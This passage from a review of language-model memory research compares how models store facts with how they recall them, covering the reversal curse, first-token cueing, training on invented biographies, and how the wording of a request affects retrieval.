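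Comparing the gaps supports their view less than it seems to, because storage scores near 100% leave little room for a gap in percentage points. Rare facts were almost six times as likely as popular ones to be missing from GPT-5's weights (9.3% against 1.6%), but only about twice as likely to go unrecalled once stored (47.1% against 22.2%). The rules for storage and knowledge also distort the gaps. If a model passes each task independently, with a probability of 0.95 for popular facts and 0.86 for rare ones, the storage rule shrinks that nine-point difference to about two points, and the knowledge rule increases it to 27.

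The older reading still holds for smaller models, since Gemma 3 4B lacked more than half of the facts in the benchmark. It may also hold for facts rarer than those in the benchmark. Even the least visited pages in the sample are from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when choosing training text. A fact that appears only in a parish newsletter could be missing from the largest model.

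### Reverse questions and recognition

Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer stored facts when the questions were reversed; Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception. Researchers call this weakness the *reversal curse*, a name from experiments that trained models on invented facts. The disadvantage disappeared when Calderon and colleagues showed the models four options. GPT-5 picked the right answer for 90.7% of stored facts with reverse questions and 86.0% with direct ones. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

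Calderon and colleagues conclude from this, in their summary for general readers, that the reversal curse is a recall problem. They think a model that can recognise the band when given Paterson's name has the association in both directions and merely fails to produce it.

A model could also answer the reverse question about Paterson correctly without any stored link from Paterson to the band. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, and the model can recall who played bass in each one. This uses only the link from band to bassist, the order in which the page gives the fact.

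Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models work this way. They trained six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of [a film]", and others put the description first. They then gave the models the descriptions and asked for the names, both as an open question and as a multiple-choice question with four options.

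| Order in the training sentences | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The open-question scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the response. After name-first training, the models could hardly ever produce the name, but they usually picked it out from a list. After description-first training, they could produce the name, but when it was one of four options they picked it little more often than the 25% expected from guessing. People in Muter's experiments also failed to recognise names that they could recall.

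Lin and colleagues also asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The fact usually began with a name, even when the question gave only a description. One model, trained on sentences that put the description before the name, wrongly credited an underwater symphony to Xavier Pendleton, one of the answer options, and chose him. This is consistent with a model that starts from the names in the options and tries to recall the description that goes with each. Such a model succeeds only if training has taught it to recall the description from the name.

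WikiProfile's facts differ from these in that a real band and its bassist may appear in many documents, in either order. A large model could therefore well have learned the link in both directions, but choosing the right answer from a list of options doesn't show that it has.

Whether failing the reverse question is a failure of storage or recall depends partly on how we count facts. If the band's line-up is one fact, the model has shown that it stored it by completing the page's text, so failing the reverse question is by definition a recall failure. If the link from band to bassist and the link from bassist to band are separate facts, the model may never have stored the second. The distinction affects the remedy, because a missing link would call for training text that states the fact in the other order.

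### What thinking recovers

When models trained to think before answering did so, they passed all four questions for 40–65% of the facts they had stored but had not recalled directly. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models have no such training, so Calderon and colleagues instructed them to reason step by step. Based on the figures in the profile table, GPT-4.1 recovered about a third of such facts this way, and Gemma 3 27B about a fifth.

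Thinking might help in ways other than improving recall. It could make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right, but variety alone would not make a fact count as known, because that requires most of the gradable answers to every question to be right. Thinking could also let the model infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues reason that inference should then also help with facts the model has not stored, and thinking rescued only 5–20% of those. They take this as a sign that thinking mainly helps models recall what they have stored.

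The contrast is suggestive, but it has weaknesses. As Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The sample is also small, since Gemini 3 Pro failed the storage tasks for only about 40 facts. Finally, many stored facts miss the standard for knowledge by a single question, while the model has typically failed more of the tests for an unstored fact. Thinking would therefore bring more of the stored facts up to the standard even if it helped equally with every question.

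*Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) proposes that the text a model generates while thinking aids recall by giving the model room for further computation and by bringing up related facts that make the right answer more likely. For reverse questions, the model could also list candidate bands and check each one, much as it can check the options in a multiple-choice question. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, but this improvement is no better evidence that the model stores the reverse link than success on multiple-choice questions is.

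Calderon and colleagues emphasise that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, but popular facts had less room to improve. Thinking recovered about 65% of the popular facts that the model had stored but not directly recalled, compared with 52% of the rare ones, so rare facts remain harder to recover.

Across the strongest models, 10–20% of facts were accessible only with thinking, which uses extra computation each time. Calderon and colleagues regard recognizing when a question needs thinking as an unsolved problem.

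## Supplying the start of the answer

The storage tasks in WikiProfile give a model at least 30 words of context, but a much smaller hint can also bring out a missing answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue by greedy decoding. If the answer is Bobby Paterson, for example, the reply might begin with "Bob". They call this method *First-Token Cueing*, after tip-of-the-tongue research in which the first sound of a missing word often brings back the whole word.

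### What one token recovers

Sok and colleagues tested 16 open chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The questions were in English and came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions. The main results cover only answers of two or more tokens, because the cue reveals the whole answer when it is a single token. Another model graded the responses. An author checked 200 of its grades and agreed with 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had rejected a correct answer.

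The table shows results for six of the models, with the three question sets combined.

| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors the cue corrected | Right answers the cue spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 93.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 85.0% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
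| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Across the 16 models, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the cue corrected stayed between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models.

Supplying a token improves accuracy only if the token is correct. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. The neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by less than one point.

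Llama 3.1 8B is also least certain at the first token of its answer. Researchers measure this uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Entropy drops sharply after the first token. Some drop is inevitable, because the start of a name limits how it can end. But entropy at the first token also predicts whether the answer will be right almost as well as average entropy over the whole answer, and much better than entropy at the second or third token.

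Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, found much the same in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had more concentrated first-token probabilities about 82% of the time. This single measurement predicted errors at least as well as sampling ten more answers and checking how many agreed in meaning. It misses errors that a model makes with high confidence.

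Sok and colleagues also supplied longer pieces of the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer pieces corrected beyond that. In the largest model of each family, 15% to 19% of errors remained even when the reply began with the entire correct answer. These errors are weak evidence about recall, because some may be grading mistakes and sometimes a model extends a correct answer into a wrong one, as when Llama 3.1 8B turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River".

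Getting the first token right often isn't enough to produce a correct answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a paper also titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, adjusted the final hidden state of eight models so that the right first token received as much support as it typically does in the model's correct answers. The right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of the cases where it hadn't before, but only 30% to 38% of the full answers were correct. The questions were hard, and no model answered more than 28% of them correctly without help.

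The cue also helped every model in all seven languages of a multilingual question set, but the gains varied. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 72.6% in English and from 32.2% to 50.3% in Korean, but only from 43.5% to 52.4% in Russian. Sok and colleagues suggest this is because the first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter, while a single Korean character narrows down the answer much further. Longer first tokens also helped more within English.

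### Guessing from the first letter

Sok and colleagues note that guessing could also explain this pattern. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris on hearing that it starts with "P". A corrected error therefore doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. The researchers call such errors *cue-recoverable* until other evidence shows that they are recall failures.

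They began by listing, for each question, the most probable first tokens that together held 95% of the probability. This list included the right start for 43% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B, and the cue corrected 54% of those errors. For the other 57%, the right start was not on the list, and the cue corrected 40%. Guessing is a greater concern in this second group, because the model's most probable first tokens did not point to the answer.

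If the cue worked by giving the answer away, it should help most when only one answer begins that way. Sok and colleagues compared the cue with the best result possible using the model's own list of starts. When the right start was missing from that list, the cue's advantage was about 8 points for starts that belonged to a single answer in the question set, and 10 to 16 points for starts shared by 2 to 20 answers. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just guessing the answer from the cue, but the question set contains only a fraction of the answers a model might consider, so a start that is unique in the set may be shared by many answers outside it.

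### The crossed-cue control

A stronger test compares the right start with an equally plausible wrong one. Sok and colleagues ran this *crossed-cue control* on four models, using only questions whose right start was missing from the model's list. They paired questions from the same set that had the same broad type of answer, such as a person, a place or a date. They then ran each question twice, once with its own right start and once with its partner's.

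Suppose one question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and the other asks which hosted the 1908 Olympics (London). Each question is paired with both "P" and "L", so each token is the right cue once and the wrong cue once. This cancels out any effect of the token itself, such as "Leon" being easy to continue with "ardo" whatever the question. The researchers excluded pairs in which one question's cue could begin an accepted answer to the other.

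They also matched the right and wrong starts so that, given the question without a cue, the model assigned neither more than about 2.7 times the probability of the other. They then measured the average entropy of each continuation. If the cue only narrowed the options, entropy should be lower after the right start in about 50% of cases.

| Model | Answer changed after the right start | Answer changed after the wrong start | More confident after the right start |
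|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models abandoned their original answers about as readily for a wrong start as for a right one, so a change of answer is not evidence that a model knows the fact. However, how confidently they continued did differ between right and wrong starts. The last column is well above 50% for all four models, which is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

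The control is evidence that the weights hold some of these facts, but it doesn't show that they hold most of them. Suppose a model recognises the right start in some cases and is otherwise equally likely to favour the right or the wrong one. A result of 66.7% would then mean that it recognised the right start in a third of cases, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and a result of 60% would mean that it did so in a fifth. These are averages, so greater confidence on one question is only weak evidence about that fact.

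Partial knowledge could also produce some of the effect. If a question asks for a French painter, a model may continue the start of a French surname more confidently than the start of a Dutch one without knowing which painter is meant. Matching the probabilities should remove part of this advantage, because a model with this partial knowledge would already assign higher probabilities to French starts. Sok and colleagues also tried narrower answer types with Llama 3.1 8B, such as cities instead of places. When they added up the confidence differences within each pair, the right starts came out ahead in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 72.2% for the broad types. The narrower types still leave room for partial knowledge, because "city" does not separate French cities from Italian ones.

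### Errors that reasoning also solves

A model can sometimes reach the same answers without a cue. Sok and colleagues asked two Llama models to reason step by step, sampled 16 responses to each question, and counted an error as solved if at least one response was right. This method solved 77% of the errors that a cue could fix for Llama 3.1 8B and 62% for Llama 3.1 70B. It solved 59% and 47% of all their errors, respectively.

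The two methods therefore tend to correct the same errors, as we would expect if many of the facts were stored. But answers that are easy to guess from their first token are also easier to guess correctly in 16 attempts, so some overlap would appear even without storage. Sok and colleagues equate success in sampled reasoning with Calderon and colleagues' criterion for stored facts, but the WikiProfile rule is much stricter because thinking is off and one correct response in 16 would not be enough.

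### Why the right start still loses

Sok and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could correct itself by trying many starts and keeping the answer with the highest total probability. They made the model begin its answer with each of the 26 letters and ten digits in turn, which gave 36 candidate answers per question. At least one candidate was right for 64.2% of questions, but choosing the most probable candidate raised accuracy only to 52.2%, from 50.0% with ordinary greedy decoding.

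The problem is that the right start has to produce a more confident continuation than the wrong start the model chose. When the model's own first character was wrong, its continuation from the right character was more confident than the median of the other 35 in 82.7% of cases, but more confident than the continuation from its own start in only 39.9%. The crossed-cue control avoids this problem because it compares two starts to which the model gave about equal probability. A model's own start has the advantage of a high initial probability, and it often leads into a familiar name that is easy to complete. For example, once a reply to the Boardwalk question begins "The Stone", "Roses" is an easy continuation regardless of which band played there.

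Ignoring the initial probability and judging only the continuation raised accuracy from 12.1% to 20.5% on questions where the first character had been wrong, but it rejected so many right answers on other questions that overall accuracy fell to 45.7%. First-Token Cueing can show which errors are recoverable, but it can't repair them, because someone has to know the answer to supply its first token. Sok and colleagues suggest that a search system could supply possible starts instead, though they have not tested this.

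### One answer under several names

A wrong start can also win because the right answer has several names. Suppose a model is asked which country developed Concorde together with France, and gives its first tokens these invented probabilities:

| First token | Answer it leads to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany" | Germany | 0.34 |
| "Britain" | Britain | 0.22 |
| "UK" | UK | 0.14 |
| "Great" | Great Britain | 0.12 |
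| All others | Other wrong answers | 0.18 |

If "Britain" always follows "Great", the three correct names have a total probability of 0.22 + 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.48. That is well above Germany's 0.34, but greedy decoding still picks "Germany" because it is the most probable single token.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem in multiple-choice tests, where a model may give some of the probability for "computer" to "PC", which isn't one of the options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this can change the model's answer. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Adding all of that to the second option would raise it only to 0.45, so the first would still win. When instruction-tuned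 models, which are further trained to follow requests, saw the options and two worked examples, the problem could have affected at most 5% of their choices.

For questions without a fixed list of options, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probability of every first token that could begin an accepted name for the right answer. They call an error a *commitment failure* if this total is at least 0.2. Across nine instruction-tuned models, the share of errors that were commitment failures rose with model size, from 16% in the smallest to 47% in Llama 3.1 70B. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often fail to give answers they know.

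The 47% figure overstates how often the model was close to giving the right answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model chose an accepted first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The measure counts all the probability of "Adam" towards Adam Smith, even if the model was always going to continue with "Levine". In the Concorde example, it would likewise count "United" towards the United Kingdom even if "States" was sure to follow.

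Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct. Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it contained an accepted name, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.7% on a mix of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. With the grader Sok and colleagues used, the same model scored about 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on Natural Questions. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that the stricter rule rejected many correct answers. That could also explain part of the rise with size, because a better model gives more correct answers for the rule to reject.

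The clearest cases are those in which the accepted starts had a total probability of at least 0.2 but the model chose a different token. They make up 10.2% of Llama 3.1 70B's errors and 6.0% of Qwen2.5 72B's. Even these errors rarely happen because the right answer's probability is split among several names. In both models, a single token typically held about 99% or more of the right answer's total, and the wrong token was about one and a half times as probable as that total. Adding up the probabilities of the different names before choosing corrected only about 2% of these errors, and about 6% in the versions of the two models without instruction tuning, where the probability was more spread out.

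Yeom and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, which raises the probability of a model's first choice whether it is right or wrong. In the clearest cases, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.33 in the smallest instruction-tuned Llama model to 0.49 in the largest. It stayed around 0.3 in the Llama models without instruction tuning.

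## Training models on invented facts

Inventing facts can remove much of the guesswork about what a model has stored, because the researcher decides which sentences about them the model sees, how often and in what form. The model can't learn these facts from any other training text. The researcher can then teach two models the same facts in different ways and compare how well they recall them.

Invented facts also let researchers make sure that a model has not seen the test questions in training. A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography, or its training text may have contained almost the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li point out in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) that deleting such questions from the text is unreliable, because a French or ungrammatical version could remain.

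### One biography or several

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They chose everything at random except the place of work, which was the employer's home city. They then used sentence templates to turn these details into short biographies. In one, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

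They trained small language models from scratch on everyone's biography. They then *fine-tuned* the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, in this case questions and answers about half of the people. A typical question was "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the training data.

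In the simplest version, each person had one biography, with the details in the same order for everyone. The models memorised these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they answered nearly all of those questions correctly, but only 9.7% of questions about the other half. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which the models got right 33% of the time and which directly follow the name in these biographies. A model five times as large did no better, even after training on each biography 1,350 times.

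More varied biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, details in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, details in random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, random orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li call this kind of variation *knowledge augmentation*. Every row uses the same facts and fine-tuning questions. A single random order probably scores worst because the birth date no longer always follows the name.

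### What the weights link to a name

To find out why variety helps, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states, to predict each detail at several points in a biography. In models trained on one fixed-order biography per person, the probe predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In models trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe predicted all six details almost perfectly before any of them had appeared. A second probe, given only the person's name, did well on the same models that answered questions well after fine-tuning.

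A model trained on fixed-order biographies can predict the later facts in each one with little use of the name. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, or over 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so by the third sentence the date and city alone identify almost everyone. The model can learn that a person born in Princeton on Anya Briar Forger's birth date went to MIT without linking MIT to her name. When a question then gives only her name, most of the information the model relied on is missing.

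This complicates WikiProfile's tests of storage. Under the benchmark's rule, a model has stored Anya's employer if it can complete her biography, even if its weights link the employer to the preceding text and hardly at all to her name. Her employer is then a stored fact that the model fails to recall, but none of the fine-tuning methods that Allen-Zhu and Li tried could repair the failure, because the problem lay in how the model had stored the fact.

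The timing of the questions matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li also ran *mixed training*, in which the models saw questions about half of the people alongside the biographies from the start. With one fixed-order biography per person, these models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. They first learned facts from the questions and answers, and later connected them with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. However, the questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary training.

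Varied text about some people can also help a model recall facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Its accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. When another language model wrote the biographies in a more natural style, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The probes showed that adding the celebrities had changed how the model stored the original people's details, linking them more directly to their names. Adding Wikipedia articles and books did not have this effect, because the extra text had to be similar in form to the biographies.

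### Learning to recall before learning the facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed learning over time. They trained small models on similar biographies, but used new wording each time a person appeared. They tested each model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

Learning had three phases. The models first picked up general patterns quickly, such as how common each university was. They then stopped improving for a while, performing only as well as a model could without knowing anything about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. The models began to learn who had studied where only after the plateau ended.

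During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that bring information from a person's name to the place where the answer is needed. Zucchet and colleagues tested how much these patterns matter by training a new model from scratch with patterns copied from another model. When the copied patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau and began learning facts much sooner. These models therefore develop much of the mechanism for recalling facts before they learn the facts themselves.

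This partly explains the celebrity effect. When some people appear more often than others, the plateau is shorter, and the mechanism the model develops for frequent names also works for rare ones. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the effect was larger in the earlier experiment because the non-celebrities had only one biography each.

The researchers also found that a confident answer is poor evidence that a model has stored a fact. As soon as the models began to learn facts about people in the training text, they began giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in it. The models were less confident about these people than about the ones they had learned, but more confident than their lack of information justified.

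Fine-tuning the models on new people then sharply reduced their accuracy on the original people within a few hundred training steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the models had probably not lost the general ability to recall facts. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main features of this decline in a simple network without attention, which suggests that the new facts were overwriting the stored associations. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final loss of accuracy but did not prevent the initial drop.

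### The reversal curse

The wordings used in training also have to vary the order in which a fact is stated. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 facts, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible.

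The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new wordings:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Smaller models and a Llama model failed in the same way. More facts, different training settings and a question-and-answer format did not help.

A model could have a weak reverse link without ever generating the right name, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes. In 11 of the 12, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. By the ranking definition of knowledge, these models showed no sign of knowing the reverse fact, even though they could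 often answer the direct question.

When a prompt contains a statement, the models can work out its reverse, so faulty logic does not explain why they fail when they have to retrieve the statement from their weights.

Berglund and colleagues tested for the same weakness with real facts by asking GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked for the child of each parent, and GPT-4 gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son.

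The comparison has several weaknesses. The pairs include only parents that GPT-4 had already named, so the true gap on these facts is 100% versus 33%. GPT-4's training to protect personal information may have made it less likely to answer, although Llama models without such training had the same difficulty. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text states each fact in each order. Berglund and colleagues think it rarely puts the parent first, but they treat the result as tentative.

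In a second *Physics of Language Models* paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) report similar failures with their biographies. Even when a question gave all six details about a person and asked only for the first name, the models almost never answered correctly. They improved only when some details came before the name in the training biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

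Order can matter even within one detail. Some models could give Anya's full birth date but not her birth year, because in training the year always followed the month and day. GPT-4 avoided a similar difficulty when asked for the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number, so it didn't have to work backward from the text.

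### Why training works in one direction

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict the next token after "Daphne Barrington is" may change how it represents Daphne Barrington, so that her name brings up the film. That training step doesn't reward the model for recalling her name from the film.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, make this precise for a network with a single layer. The network receives a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and scores each possible answer:

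score(answer) = ½ × W(answer, name) + ½ × W(answer, relation)

Training adjusts a table of numbers, W. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises W(Bob, Alice). The reverse question, "Who is Bob's wife?", depends on a different entry, W(Alice, Bob). Ma and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training a network only on husbands leaves it giving every possible wife the same score. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) also attributes the reversal curse to this asymmetry in the weights and reports that it occurs in networks with several layers.

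### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train on text in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text in its normal form and again with its parts in reverse order. They either kept names intact or divided the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens. The table shows their results for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on reverse-order questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities.

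| Fine-tuning text | Name first in training | Description first in training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Normal and reversed, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Normal and reversed, random chunks | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The size of the chunks matters because a model that learns "Barrington Daphne" still can't produce "Daphne Barrington". *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) also reports that reversing text token by token does not help.

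Results with real facts were much weaker. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and asked them to name celebrities from their parents. Reverse training raised accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6%. When a question counted as correct if any of ten attempts was right, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.4%.

Other researchers changed the training task. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, answered about 80% of reverse questions after training on facts that put the name first, while Llama answered none. Modifying the fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

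Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated what such methods teach by hiding parts of the training sentences and having models predict them. After this training, a Gemma model correctly answered 45.0% of reverse questions about the invented celebrities, and BERT answered 86.4%. When they repeated the training without ever hiding the name, so that the models never had to predict it from the description, accuracy fell to zero.

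Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states for 20 facts and their reversals. If a model stored both directions as one fact, these states should be close together. The states were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether a step from one fact's state led to that fact's reversal or to some other fact. The researchers concluded that the models had probably stored the two directions separately, but they did not rule out a more complex link between them.

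If they are right, these remedies add a missing association rather than restore access to an existing one. The reversal curse, at least with invented facts, would then occur because the model has not stored the association in the reverse direction.

Ma and colleagues make the best case for a remedy that adds no reversed facts. They prove that the one-layer network can answer reverse questions if it also learns that Alice is Alice and Bob is Bob. These statements add no information about who is married to whom, but they change which table of weights fits the training text most simply. In that table, the entry linking Bob to Alice is higher than those for other wives. In a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to about 50%.

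The plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in that larger model, so Ma and colleagues had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". This sentence is true whoever the husband is, but it trains the model to answer "Alice" when asked for the wife of "Alice's husband", a phrase that stands for Bob. This is close to the reverse prediction that Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. The method also worked poorly with longer names, reaching about 10% accuracy on names of three tokens.

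A reversal test is also fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of "A is B" does not always give a valid statement. For example, a model that does not turn "Fido is a dog" into "A dog is Fido" has not made an error.

### Teaching the form of a request first

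A request can differ from the training text in ways other than the order of the fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied *request forms*, the surface patterns used to ask for a fact, such as an unfinished sentence or a list entry. They used 2,000 invented country-capital pairs and mainly tested Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters that had already learned ordinary English.

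Training had two stages. In the first, one copy of the model learned 1,000 of the capitals only from statements such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same capitals in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B"). In the second stage, both copies learned the other 1,000 capitals from the same text, which contained only statements. Any difference in how they recalled these capitals therefore had to come from the first stage.

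The table shows how often each copy produced the right capital for 300 of the new countries, averaged over eight training runs.

| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
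| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The first copy had clearly stored the capitals, so it failed on the list entry in the third row because it couldn't recall them. Four times as much training on the new statements left that score at 0.0%. The wording at the end of the request had the largest effect on the score. Changing the list entry to "- Capital of X is" raised the first copy's score to 94.8%, while adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before a request made little difference.

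Neither copy had seen the list entry in training, but it differs from the first-stage label only by a hyphen. The 97.7% therefore shows that practice with a form carries over to new facts, but it is weaker evidence that practice carries over to new forms. Requests that shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with the practised forms improved much less (last two rows).

The model's learning in the first stage did not depend on true facts. Jang and colleagues trained one copy on labels that gave every country another country's capital. It later produced the right new capital for 63.9% of list entries, compared with 90.0% for a copy that had practised with currencies. Practising just 5% of the new capitals in the five forms raised the score for the other capitals from 0.0% to 38.1%, while extra rewordings of the statements raised it to only 0.3%.

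### Changing the hidden state before the answer

Jang and colleagues then looked for the cause in the hidden state of the last token before the answer, which they call the *context state*. They ran the statements-only copy on "The capital of X is" and saved this state from an early layer. When they ran the model on the list entry and replaced its state with the saved one, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Putting the state from the list entry into the unfinished statement cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

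A saved state could restore a capital even when it didn't contain the answer. States from requests about other countries' capitals restored 95.1% of the capitals, and states from requests about currencies restored 94.6%. A random state of the same size restored none. The capitals therefore had to come from the rest of the computation, which is strong evidence that the weights held them all along.

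Much of the effect resembles replacing the final colon with "is", because even the state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% at the same layer. At a slightly later layer, that state restored almost nothing, while states from requests about a country still restored at least 70%, so the effect there depended on more than the last word.

A single direction, meaning one fixed set of numbers added to the hidden state, accounted for most of the difference. Jang and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the state after "The value of X:" from the state after "The value of X is", so it contained nothing about capitals. Adding it to the list entry's state raised accuracy from 0.0% to 92.1%. The full average difference between the statement and list states restored 94.5%, but only 1.0% after they removed this direction from it.

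In their last experiment, they trained the model on the same statements about the new capitals as before, but shifted the context state before each capital towards the states produced by other request forms. They then tested the model without shifting its state. It answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after training without the shift and 10.0% after training with random shifts. They had not used that request to calculate the shift. The model still completed the unfinished statement correctly 99.5% of the time.

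This resembles encoding specificity in people. The shifted state gave the model some of the later cue's information during learning, without the words that normally produce it. As with the biographies, how the model stored the fact determined which requests could later retrieve it.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that a model can store a fact and still fail every time it is asked for that fact in a particular, reasonable way. They are less informative about how often this happens in large models, which learn from far more varied text.

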